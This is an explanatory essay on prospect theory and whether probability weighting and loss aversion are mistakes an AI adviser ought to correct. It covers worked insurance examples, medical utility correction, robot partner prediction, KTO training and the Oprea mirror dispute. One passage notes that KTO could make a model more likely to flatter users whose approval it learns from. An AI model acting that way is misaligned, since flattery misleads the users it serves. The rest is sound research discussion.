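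When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight on each one is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Suppose you roll a die and win that many dollars if the number is even, or pay that many if it is odd. The weight on winning $6 is w(1/6), and the weight on winning $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6). Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The 1979 version of the theory weighted each probability separately, and without an extra rule it could predict that people would choose a gamble plainly worse than another.

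The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, along with its expected value, and asked them to choose between it and a series of certain amounts. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters for each student and reported the medians. The medians don't fit every choice. For example, the students typically wanted a possible win of $202 before they would risk losing $100 on a coin toss, but the median parameters imply $274.

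### Four attitudes to risk

Together, the two functions produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table gives the students' median valuations of gambles on $100.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median valuation | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeks risk |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Avoids risk |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids risk |
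| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks risk |

The first row helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets, and the third why they buy insurance. In the last row, people turn down a certain loss of $85 and gamble on the small chance of losing nothing. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes, though not in every choice.

### A three-dollar insurance policy

Suppose someone borrows a tool and has a 10% chance of damaging it, which would cost them $25. A policy that covers the loss costs $3. The expected loss is 0.10 × $25 = $2.50. We can calculate the most they would pay for the policy under prospect theory as follows.

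1. **The weight on the loss.** 0.10^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.90^0.69 is 0.930, which add up to 1.134. Raising 1.134 to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200. The weight is 0.204 / 1.200 = 0.170.
2. **The value of the loss.** 25^0.88 is 16.99, so v(−25) = −2.25 × 16.99 = −38.23.
3. **The value of going uninsured.** 0.170 × −38.23 = −6.50.
4. **The certain payment that feels just as bad.** If 2.25 × c^0.88 = 6.50, then c^0.88 = 2.89, and c = 2.89^(1/0.88) = $3.34.

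The person would pay up to $3.34, so an assistant that serves the predicted preference buys the $3 policy. An assistant that treats the weighting as an error uses the 10% probability instead of the 0.170 weight and declines the policy. Over a hundred such risks, declining would save the person about $50 on average, because the policies would cost $300 and the expected losses would total $250.

Loss aversion has no effect on this result. The premium and the damage are both losses, so the 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels out. The curvature of the value function does affect the result, and an assistant has to decide whether to treat that as an error too.

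| What the assistant keeps | Most it would pay | Policy at $3 | Policy at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting and curve | $3.34 | Buys | Buys |
| Weighting only | $4.25 | Buys | Buys |
| Curve only | $1.83 | Declines | Declines |
| Neither | $2.50 | Declines | Buys |

The third assistant corrects only the probability weighting, and so, oddly, it turns down a $2 insurance policy against an expected loss of $2.50. In the original preferences, overweighting the probability of the loss more than offset the curve of the value function, which makes people willing to gamble over losses. Correcting one supposed bias at a time can therefore make advice worse.

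Insuring a house can still make sense. Suppose a person has $200,000, faces a 1% chance of losing $150,000 of it, and has a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth. Based on expected utility alone, they should be willing to pay up to about $2,750 to avoid an expected loss of $1,500. For the $25 tool, they should be willing to pay less than a cent more than the expected loss.

### Is the weighting a mistake?

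A decision weight describes how much a probability influences a choice, so somebody can know that a risk is 10% and still give it a weight of 0.17. The students in the 1992 experiment, for example, could see the exact probability on the screen. Bernheim and his colleagues favour judging mistakes by whether the person misunderstood the options, and by that standard there may be no mistake here.

A better reason to call it a mistake is that equal reductions in risk get unequal weight. Cutting the chance of a loss from 10% to zero lowers its weight by 0.170, while cutting it from 40% to 30% lowers its weight by only 0.064, even though both cuts prevent the same number of losses. An assistant that followed these weights would pay far more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a large one by the same amount, so over many decisions the person would suffer more losses for the same money.

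The person might reply that eliminating a risk lets them stop thinking about it. In that case they are partly buying peace of mind, which a calculation that includes only the $25 leaves out. The assistant could ask whether they would otherwise worry about the tool all weekend. If they say yes, $3 may be a good price, and if they say they would forget about it, the case for declining is stronger.

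### When losses hurt more

Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. A coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 is worth $25 on average, but most of the students would have refused it, since they wanted a possible win of about $202 to risk losing $100.

If losing $100 really does hurt a person about twice as much as winning $100 pleases them, refusing the bet looks like a reasonable preference, and an adviser who counts only the dollars ignores how the loss would feel. If a second person expects the loss to hurt that much and it wouldn't, they have a false belief about their own feelings, and refusing is a mistake. A third person might expect no special pain and refuse anyway. All three make the same choice, and Tversky and Kahneman recorded only choices, not feelings. Telling these people apart requires other experiments, which the next section discusses.

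Even if a loss would really hurt, that doesn't settle whether the assistant should take the toss. It has to weigh an evening's disappointment against money that the person may enjoy for longer, and multiplying the loss by 2.25 doesn't do that. An assistant that multiplied each loss by 2.25 would refuse a hundred tosses in a row, even though taking them all would gain the person $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of ending up behind. An assistant can also affect how much the losses hurt. By reporting only the total, it could spare the person from hearing about some fifty losses, and the total would probably be a gain.

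### Should advice change with the wording?

Suppose somebody has just received $25, and the assistant offers them a choice in one of two wordings. In the first, they can either pay $5 or face a 10% chance of losing the $25. In the second, they can either keep $20 for certain or have a 90% chance of keeping the $25. Both wordings lead to the same amounts of money with the same probabilities.

In the first wording, the person thinks about losses and would pay at most $3.34, so they decline. In the second, they think about gains. The weight on a 90% chance of a gain is 0.712, which makes the gamble worth 25 × 0.712^(1/0.88) = $16.99. They would give up as much as $8.01 to avoid the risk, so they take the $20. An assistant that followed the predicted preference would reverse its advice when it reworded its question.

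Bernheim and Rangel would treat the wording as an ancillary condition, which an adviser should ignore. Their criterion does not rank insuring against not insuring at any price between $3.34 and $8.01. Below $3.34, the person insures under both wordings, so the criterion supports buying the $3 policy. An adviser who compared expected losses would turn that policy down.

A reference point sometimes reflects a person's circumstances, not just the wording of a choice. A $55,000 salary means something different to someone who earned $60,000 last year and took on rent to match than to someone who earned $50,000. Prospect theory doesn't specify the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they have no formal theory of framing.

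People also differ in how much the wording affects them. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, ran experiments with real money on undergraduates and MBA students. Most participants ignored the loss frame and behaved as if they were evaluating the net payment. The reversal in the example should not happen for them. In one of the datasets that Seror analysed, 14% of people's choices followed simple rules more closely than standard prospect theory could account for. This fell to 1.4% when the model used the best of six reference points for each person. An assistant that assumed everyone compares outcomes with what they have now would misread some of its users.

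### Removing the bias from what people say

Doctors and health economists often need a number for how good or bad a condition is. They can get one by asking patients about a gamble. Suppose an operation would either restore a patient with chronic pain to full health or kill them, and the patient says they would accept it only if the chance of success were at least 90%. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, expected utility theory implies that life with the pain is worth 0.90 to them.

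Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, argue that such numbers are biased because people don't answer these questions the way expected utility assumes. Different ways of asking should give the same utility, but they give systematically different ones. The paper uses prospect theory to correct the answers, then expected utility to recommend a decision.

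Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give the formula. They take the patient's present condition as the reference point, so full health is a gain and death is a loss. If U is the utility of the present condition and p the stated probability, the patient is indifferent when

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

The plus and minus signs mark the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is loss aversion. Solving for U gives

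U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 values, that is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65. The condition looks much worse at 0.65 than at 0.90, so treating it looks much more worthwhile.

If the real operation has an 80% chance of success, an assistant using the corrected utility would advise accepting it, whereas the uncorrected utility favours refusing and the patient has said they would refuse anything below 90%. Correcting only the weighting gives a utility of 0.81, which still slightly favours refusing. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the patient's loss aversion is a bias. They may simply care more about keeping the life they have than about improving it. Their loss aversion can't be defended here as a forecast of how the loss will feel, though, since a patient who dies in surgery won't feel it.

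This method assumes that a person's interests lie in the utilities that remain after the correction, and that expected utility is the right way to act on them. It is a mathematical version of the preference purification that Infante and colleagues criticise. In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between two ways of asking, which is good evidence that it explains the discrepancy. But two methods can agree on a number that leaves out something the patient cares about. The correction also applies typical parameters to people who may not be typical. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend it when there is no way to work through the biases with the person in an interactive session, but an assistant usually could do that.

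The 2005 study asked 65 economics students about two health states in five different ways. Prospect theory did better than expected utility when students compared a certain outcome with a gamble, but no better when they compared two gambles. An easier way for an assistant to avoid much of the bias might therefore be to ask questions in which both options carry some risk.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot that moves among people and learns what they want from their preferences between uncertain outcomes, including rare collisions. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, a learner that assumed prospect theory recovered reward functions with substantially lower regret than one that assumed expected utility. If users follow prospect theory, a robot that ignores this will confuse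 how heavily they weight a collision with how bad they think it is.

### Predicting a partner

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) used prospect theory to predict people's choices without correcting them. A person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. A robot that used the Boltzmann model predicted that people would choose the unstable tower, so it reached for the cups that tower required.

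In the laboratory, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and this robot often got in their way. A robot that used prospect theory predicted the stable tower and fetched cups that helped. Teams with the prospect theory robot finished faster, and participants marginally preferred it, though only ten people took part.

Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower "suboptimal", but their robot helps people build it because its job is to support the person's plan. That is easy to accept when the supposed mistake loses one point in 21. The same design would be harder to defend in a financial assistant that predicted a client's worst decision and prepared the paperwork for it in advance.

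The study also shows that an assistant can't just adopt the 1992 parameters. With those, a 20% chance of 105 points is worth about 22.8 points, so the theory predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, in line with the first row of the fourfold table. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted the parameters to their participants' choices. Perhaps people weighted the odds differently because they had learned them by watching towers fall rather than by reading a percentage. Prospect theory is flexible enough to describe both groups, so an assistant needs data about the particular person and situation before its forecasts are useful.

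### Training a chatbot with a value function

Developers commonly train language models on pairs of answers, after people have marked which of the two they prefer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a verdict of good or bad on a single answer. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The method measures how much more likely the model has become to give an answer than it was before this stage of training, and compares this with a reference point based on the model's average change:

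value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here r is the logarithm of the change in the answer's probability, z₀ is the reference point, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The number β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set how much good and bad answers count. Training raises the total value, so the model learns to give good answers more often and bad ones less often.

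KTO uses little of the 1992 theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues drop probability weighting because users never see the full range of answers a model might give. They replace the power function with σ to make training more stable. By default, they also set the two λs equal, which removes loss aversion. When they made bad answers count twice as much as good ones, the score on one set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. The reference point and the S-shaped curve helped. KTO matched or beat the leading method for training on pairs in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a mathematics test, it scored 53.5, compared with 40.0 for that method.

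These results show that the formula works well for training. They are weak evidence about what people value, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. KTO treats whatever people approve of as being in the user's interest. If people approve of answers that flatter them, it makes flattery more likely.

KTO also implicitly treats some verdicts as mistakes. Its curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a verdict that conflicts strongly with what the model has learned has almost no influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since such a verdict may be a labelling error, but they warn that KTO could also ignore necessary examples that are hard to learn. When people disagree about an answer, the default version favours the majority. KTO could therefore treat a person's unusual but considered preferences as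 noise, both because they conflict with what the model has learned and because most people don't share them.

Developers have continued to use and extend KTO. *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to making reasoning models more factual. *Humanline* (2025) restores prospect theory's distortion of probabilities, which KTO left out, by selecting training answers according to how likely people would perceive them to be. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, by contrast, treat that distortion as a bias to remove before advising anyone.

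## Are the choices that prospect theory describes mistakes?

An adviser who corrects someone's choices for probability weighting and loss aversion assumes that both are mistakes. Some economists have tested this assumption by taking the risk out of gambles and checking whether people still make the same odd choices. Others have shown people their own inconsistent choices and asked whether they want to change them. Other researchers soon disputed the results of both approaches.

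### Gambles without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, so this set paid $22.50 for certain. Participants worked down a list, choosing each time between the boxes and a fixed sum that rose by a dollar per row. The row where they switched to the fixed sum showed how much they valued the boxes.

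A mirror has a correct price. This one is worth $22.50, so someone who would swap it for $18 is giving away $4.50. No attitude to risk can justify that, because a mirror involves no risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The lotteries produced the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman had found, in which people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. The pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. If half the boxes hold a loss of $10 and half a gain of $12, the mirror pays $1 for certain, but on average participants wanted a gain of more than $12 before they would accept.

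People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 59% of participants as showing the patterns at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. Another 22% showed them in both, but more strongly in lotteries. Only 14% showed them in lotteries alone, as everyone would if the patterns were purely an attitude to risk.

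Oprea suggests that people make a rough estimate to avoid the effort of working out how to approach the problem. Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The patterns were stronger in people who answered quickly, gave different answers to a repeated question, or doubted their own choices. When students did the task for five times the money, the fourfold pattern was weaker overall, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

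Oprea concludes that these patterns reveal little about people's tastes for risk or loss, and that policymakers should not accommodate the patterns when judging what is good for people. An assistant that accepted this would decline the $3 policy on the borrowed tool. Oprea denies that valuations like these reliably reveal people's preferences about risk, but not that people have such preferences. He and two colleagues have used a similar method on choices between earlier and later payments. They attribute hyperbolic discounting, the tendency that made Alice put off her paper, mainly to the difficulty of comparing such payments.

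### Did people understand the boxes?

Uri Simonsohn summarised a critique of Oprea's study on the blog Data Colada, which he wrote with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu in 2025. Oprea's participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a simple lottery before they valued the lotteries, and four about its mirror before they valued the mirrors. About 75% got at least one wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of each mirror was its correct price, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

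The critics also counted incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier studies by other researchers. Even participants who made no errors on the questions gave incoherent answers more often than those in any of the earlier studies.

Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose a quarter of participants pick a sum at random between $0 and $25, and everyone else prices the mirrors correctly. The random answers average $12.50. The mirror with 10 full boxes is worth $2.50, but its average valuation will be 0.75 × $2.50 + 0.25 × $12.50 = $5. The mirror with 90 full boxes is worth $22.50, but its average valuation will be $20. The group seems to overvalue small proportions and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it has that tendency. The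 median valuations are still correct. Careless people will probably be careless about both lotteries and mirrors, which would also explain the correlation between the two.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach participants, not test them. Participants could guess as often as they liked, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the start of the series to the end. Only 10% of participants consistently answered as if they had mistaken a mirror for a lottery.

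Oprea also argued that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors, the average valuation of every mirror still differed from the correct price in the direction of prospect theory. About three-quarters of wrong valuations went in that direction, and the correlation between valuations of lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before.

These figures don't rule out carelessness. Someone who picks at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue the mirror with 10 full boxes nine times in ten, and will undervalue the one with 90 full boxes just as often. Most careless errors therefore look like the patterns prospect theory describes. Oprea has a better argument against the idea that people simply mistook mirrors for lotteries, which is that people who made more errors on the questions also showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries, where they couldn't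 have made that mistake.

Oprea might accept much of the point about carelessness, since he thinks people cope with problems that are hard to evaluate by answering hastily. It matters more whether people were equally careless in the earlier experiments that supported prospect theory, and the gap between 21% and 3% suggests that they weren't. The mirrors show that people can produce these patterns by mistake, but not how often they do so when choosing an insurance policy.

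Simple choices between two options avoid part of the problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split. In an experiment of this kind by Wu, described by Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not with mirrors. Even with lotteries, only about half of them took a 10% chance. But Oprea's original paper cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices over mirrors and lotteries, so simple choices haven't settled the question either.

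### Does an explanation replace the theory?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but argues that it supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented these patterns as rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also didn't think the patterns were limited to risk. They based the theory partly on perception, noting that people judge brightness and temperature relative to what they are used to. On this view, one would expect the same distortions in riskless payments.

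Part of the confusion comes from the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for rankings that reflect a person's welfare, while most economists use it for whatever people choose. Wakker says the claim that prospect theory doesn't describe true preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky said if "preference" has Oprea's meaning, and is false if it has the usual one. People still weight probabilities the way prospect theory describes, though complexity may help to explain why.

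This dispute matters more to a forecaster than to an assistant. Both economists think the patterns are a poor guide to people's interests, and Wakker helped develop the method for removing them from patients' answers. But a particular user's choice isn't necessarily a mistake just because the theory's inventors considered the patterns irrational.

### Asking people whether they were wrong

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people judge their own choices. They studied six *axioms*, rules of consistent choice that economists commonly treat as part of rationality. Under one axiom, removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change which of the others you pick. Suppose someone chooses a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. If they switch to the chance of $6 when the chance of $7 is removed, they have broken the rule.

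The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first decided which rules they wanted to follow. If they selected a rule, it might later be used to choose a gamble for them, with real money at stake. If they didn't, they would make that choice themselves. About 85% selected each sensible rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A". Only about 10% selected these.

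Participants then made choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

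Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves regard as mistakes. The figure varies a great deal between rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit the rule | The same for the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep your choice when an option you didn't want disappears | 78% | 14% |
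| Transitivity | If you take A over B and B over C, take A over C | 66% | 0% |
| Branch independence | Ignore an outcome that both gambles share | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | Keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with better chances of winning larger prizes | 29% | 44% |

Independence is the most relevant rule for prospect theory, because expected utility requires it and probability weighting violates it. The 1992 version of prospect theory satisfies transitivity and dominance, so people who correct violations of those rules aren't correcting choices that the theory predicts. The evidence that people regard violations as mistakes is therefore weak for independence.

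It was weaker still in an online experiment on independence with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule in 31% as well. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

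Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data with methods that allowed for repeated answers by the same person. They tested whether people corrected violations of each rule more often than violations of its opposite. The difference was statistically reliable for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. But there were few data for some of the others. For example, participants broke the opposite of the consistency rule only seven times, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference even if one existed.

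Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. People who had selected the rule and broken it corrected about 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule, which tells them to switch when an unwanted option disappears. This confirms the original result for the rule about irrelevant alternatives, though with a smaller effect. However, 51% of participants selected the opposite rule, which shows how easily people agree to a rule on a screen.

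Bayle and colleagues recount earlier tests of this kind. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse gave people arguments for independence and found that they kept breaking it, as Tversky and Paul Slovic had found fifty years earlier. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject independence, but also that they may not see how their choices break it. An assistant should respect a considered rejection, but it could try to explain a conflict that somebody hasn't understood.

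### When people break the rules on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive, because it showed each sensible rule next to its absurd opposite and gave people no reason to break it. They dropped the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and used gambles in which someone might break a rule to avoid regret. In this example, a single random draw decides what both gambles pay.

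| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%. By the dominance rule, everyone should take A. But someone might choose B to avoid the regret they would feel if they took A and the last column came up, where A pays nothing and B pays €30.

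In the main experiment, 237 people chose which rules to follow, made their choices and then reviewed every choice, including those that broke no rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still broke it. About a quarter of all cases fit either description, and roughly 70% of those were intentional.

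That percentage depends on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who selected a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 75% to 45% for consistency. Leaving out people who never wanted a rule removes many of those most likely to break it on purpose. But if they are included, someone who didn't understand a rule, declined it and then clicked through the review without changing anything is counted as breaking it intentionally.

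The way the gambles appeared on screen also mattered. About 52% of people broke the dominance rule at least once, but nobody did when Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to 112 other people as plain lists of prizes and chances. The list makes the better gamble obvious, but it also hides the comparisons that could cause regret, so we can't tell from this result whether the first group had overlooked the better gamble or were avoiding regret.

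According to Herweg and colleagues, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball gave people the same decision in two forms, as a simple gamble and as a gamble made up of stages. People chose separately in each form, then saw both together and could reconsider. On average they revised their choices towards what independence requires. This is better evidence that some violations are mistakes than people's endorsement of an abstract rule, because they were responding to their own conflicting answers. It doesn't show which of the remaining violations people would defend.

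In an earlier version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who break these rules would rather delegate to someone who makes rational decisions for them. This is close to the question an assistant faces, because participants who selected a rule agreed to have it determine their choices between gambles they hadn't seen. About 83% of participants selected dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. Many people would therefore delegate some decisions without accepting every rule that economists call rational.

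### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of finding improvable choices, meaning choices that a perfect optimiser with the same information and aims would change. Their experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They focused on two patterns different from the ones Oprea studied.

One pattern is a strong dislike of small risks. Participants chose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $30, where the certain sum was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payout. They took the certain sum 74% of the time. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have taken it half the time.

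The other pattern is the *common ratio effect*. Suppose someone takes $25 for certain over an 80% chance of $30. Dividing both chances by five gives a choice between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the person should still prefer the $25, because the second choice is equivalent to a one-in-five chance of facing the first. But many people switch to the $30. Probability weighting explains why. With the 1992 numbers, an 80% chance has 0.61 times the weight of certainty, while a 16% chance has about 0.90 times the weight of a 20% chance. Across all the problems, people took the safer option about 15 percentage points less often when the researchers scaled down the chances.

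The three tests gave different verdicts on these patterns.

| Test | Sign that a choice is improvable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person misdescribes the chances or the prizes | The patterns are not due to misunderstanding |
| Confidence | The person says they are unsure of their choice | The absence of the patterns looks improvable |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in a riskless task, where it is an error | The patterns look improvable |

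Bernheim and colleagues tested understanding by having people fill in a table of each option's chances and prizes. People made errors in only 11% of these tables. Those who filled them in correctly took the certain sum slightly more often (75%) than those who didn't (67%), and showed a larger common ratio effect. So misunderstanding doesn't explain the patterns. But someone can copy the chances correctly and still combine them badly, which is one reason such tests miss wrong choices.

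The confidence test asks people how sure they are, on a scale from 0 to 100. A low rating may be a reasonable sign that someone chose badly, but it can also have other causes. When the researchers asked people why they weren't fully confident, many said that the gamble might not pay off. Someone can be certain that a bet is right for them and still be unsure that they will win it. Others found the two options almost equally good, so choosing either would make little difference to them. An assistant that treated every hesitation as a sign of error would interfere most often in choices where its help made little difference.

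Oprea's mirrors use pattern matching. Bernheim and colleagues replaced each gamble with a sure payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30, so that one option was always worth more. People made errors that resembled their choices between gambles. This could mean that the same faulty reasoning lies behind both, or people may have mistaken the riskless task for a gamble. When the researchers emphasised that there was no risk, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, the patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the gambles.

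This weakens the case for calling these two patterns mistakes. It doesn't show that they are preferences, since a choice can pass all three tests and still have room for improvement. Risk may also make a problem harder to think about. Oprea describes bidding experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which the share of people who bid too much was 20 percentage points lower when the researchers removed the uncertainty. If risk itself causes some errors, a riskless copy of the problem will not reveal them. Bernheim and colleagues also didn't test the fourfold pattern or loss aversion in these experiments, so their results don't directly contradict Oprea's.

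### What an assistant could conclude about one user

Suppose an assistant sees a user about to pay $3 to insure a $25 tool against a 10% risk. If it relied on Oprea's percentages, it would conclude that the choice was probably a mistake, because most of his participants showed the same pattern when there was no risk. But critics dispute those percentages, and even if the percentages are right, they come from people pricing imaginary boxes on a website. The odds of a mistake are just as uncertain in studies of rules of choice. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people corrected 66% of their violations of transitivity, while Herweg and colleagues classified 73% of the clear violations of the same rule as intentional.

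The assistant can learn more by testing the individual. It might ask whether they would rather pay $3 or a tenth of a $25 bill, with no chance involved. If they choose the tenth, which is $2.50, but still want the insurance, an arithmetic error is probably not the reason, and the assistant should take seriously the possibility that they dislike the risk. If they choose to pay $3 in both cases, they have made a mistake about the bill, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that they are also making one about the insurance. They may have misread the question, though, so the assistant should check that first.

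The assistant could also show the user two of their own choices that conflict, such as buying this policy and turning down the same protection when an advertisement worded it differently. The user may change one choice or explain that they had a reason for both. To get an honest answer, the assistant should mention reasons for keeping the choices as well as for changing them. It shouldn't give much weight to a quick "yes" to a general offer such as "Shall I keep your choices consistent from now on?", because half the people in one experiment agreed to a rule that would have made their choices inconsistent.

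Asking all these questions takes up the user's time, and declining the $3 policy would save them only 50 cents on average, so the assistant might as well buy it. It would have much more reason to ask if the same user were about to move their whole pension into cash.

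## If two processes drive behaviour, which one shows what the person wants?

In Oprea's experiments, people who answered quickly showed the patterns of prospect theory more strongly. Many psychologists would explain this with a *dual-process account*, the view that behaviour comes from a fast, habitual process and a slow, deliberate one. A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. Those who check notice that the bat alone would then cost $1.10 and work out that the ball costs 5 cents.

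Evans and Stanovich (2013), prominent defenders of the account, argue that fast processes run by themselves and supply a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. The slower reasoning lets people think through hypothetical situations and relies heavily on working memory, the small amount of information someone can hold in mind at once.

This suggests a simple rule: an assistant should treat what people choose deliberately as what they want, and an impulse that gets in the way as a mistake. By this rule, someone who plans in the morning to cook but orders a takeaway that evening really wants to cook.

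### Habits and plans

Reinforcement learning researchers make a similar distinction. In *model-free* learning, a person or animal stores a value for each act and adjusts it after each result. In *model-based* learning, they use their own model of the world to work out where each act will lead. Letrouit (2023) equates model-free learning with the fast process and model-based learning with the slow one, and says the balance between them shifts with stress and the complexity of the decision.

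The simplest model-free rule is

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose someone's stored value for ordering from a favourite restaurant is 8, cooking is worth 5 to them, and α is 0.2. The restaurant then changes its chef, and its dinners are now worth only 2. After one bad dinner the stored value falls to 6.8, then to 5.84, 5.07 and 4.46, so a person acting purely on habit orders four bad dinners before they cook. Someone who plans could read a review of the new chef and cook that same evening.

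Psychologists separate the two kinds of learning with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In one common version, the player chooses between two spaceships. One usually flies to a red planet and sometimes to a purple one, and the other does the reverse. On each planet the player picks one of two aliens, who may give the player a coin. The chances of getting a coin change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

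The table shows what each kind of learning favours after a trip in the first spaceship.

| Result of the trip | Model-free learning | Model-based learning |
|---|---|---|
| Red planet (usual), coin | Take the first again | Take the first again |
| Red planet (usual), no coin | Switch | Switch |
| Purple planet (rare), coin | Take the first again | Switch |
| Purple planet (rare), no coin | Switch | Take the first again |

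After a rare flight to the purple planet ends with a coin, a model-free learner chooses the same spaceship again, while a model-based learner switches to the other one because it is more likely to fly there. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

Both kinds of learning in this game are ways of getting coins. Repeating the first choice after a rare flight is a mistake because the player wants coins and has misjudged how to get them. The person with the favourite restaurant also wanted a good dinner, and their habit is out of date. An observer can therefore use the task to detect habits, but not to decide which process to trust when someone's plans and impulses aim at different things.

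### Do a person's values lie in their plans?

Luke Muehlhauser proposed an answer in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, which discusses how AI systems could learn human values. Drawing on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, he described three brain systems that assign values to options and together produce choices. Two are the model-based and model-free systems. The third, the Pavlovian system, produces built-in reactions such as approaching food. In one experiment, animals approached food even though doing so made it move away and retreating would have brought it closer.

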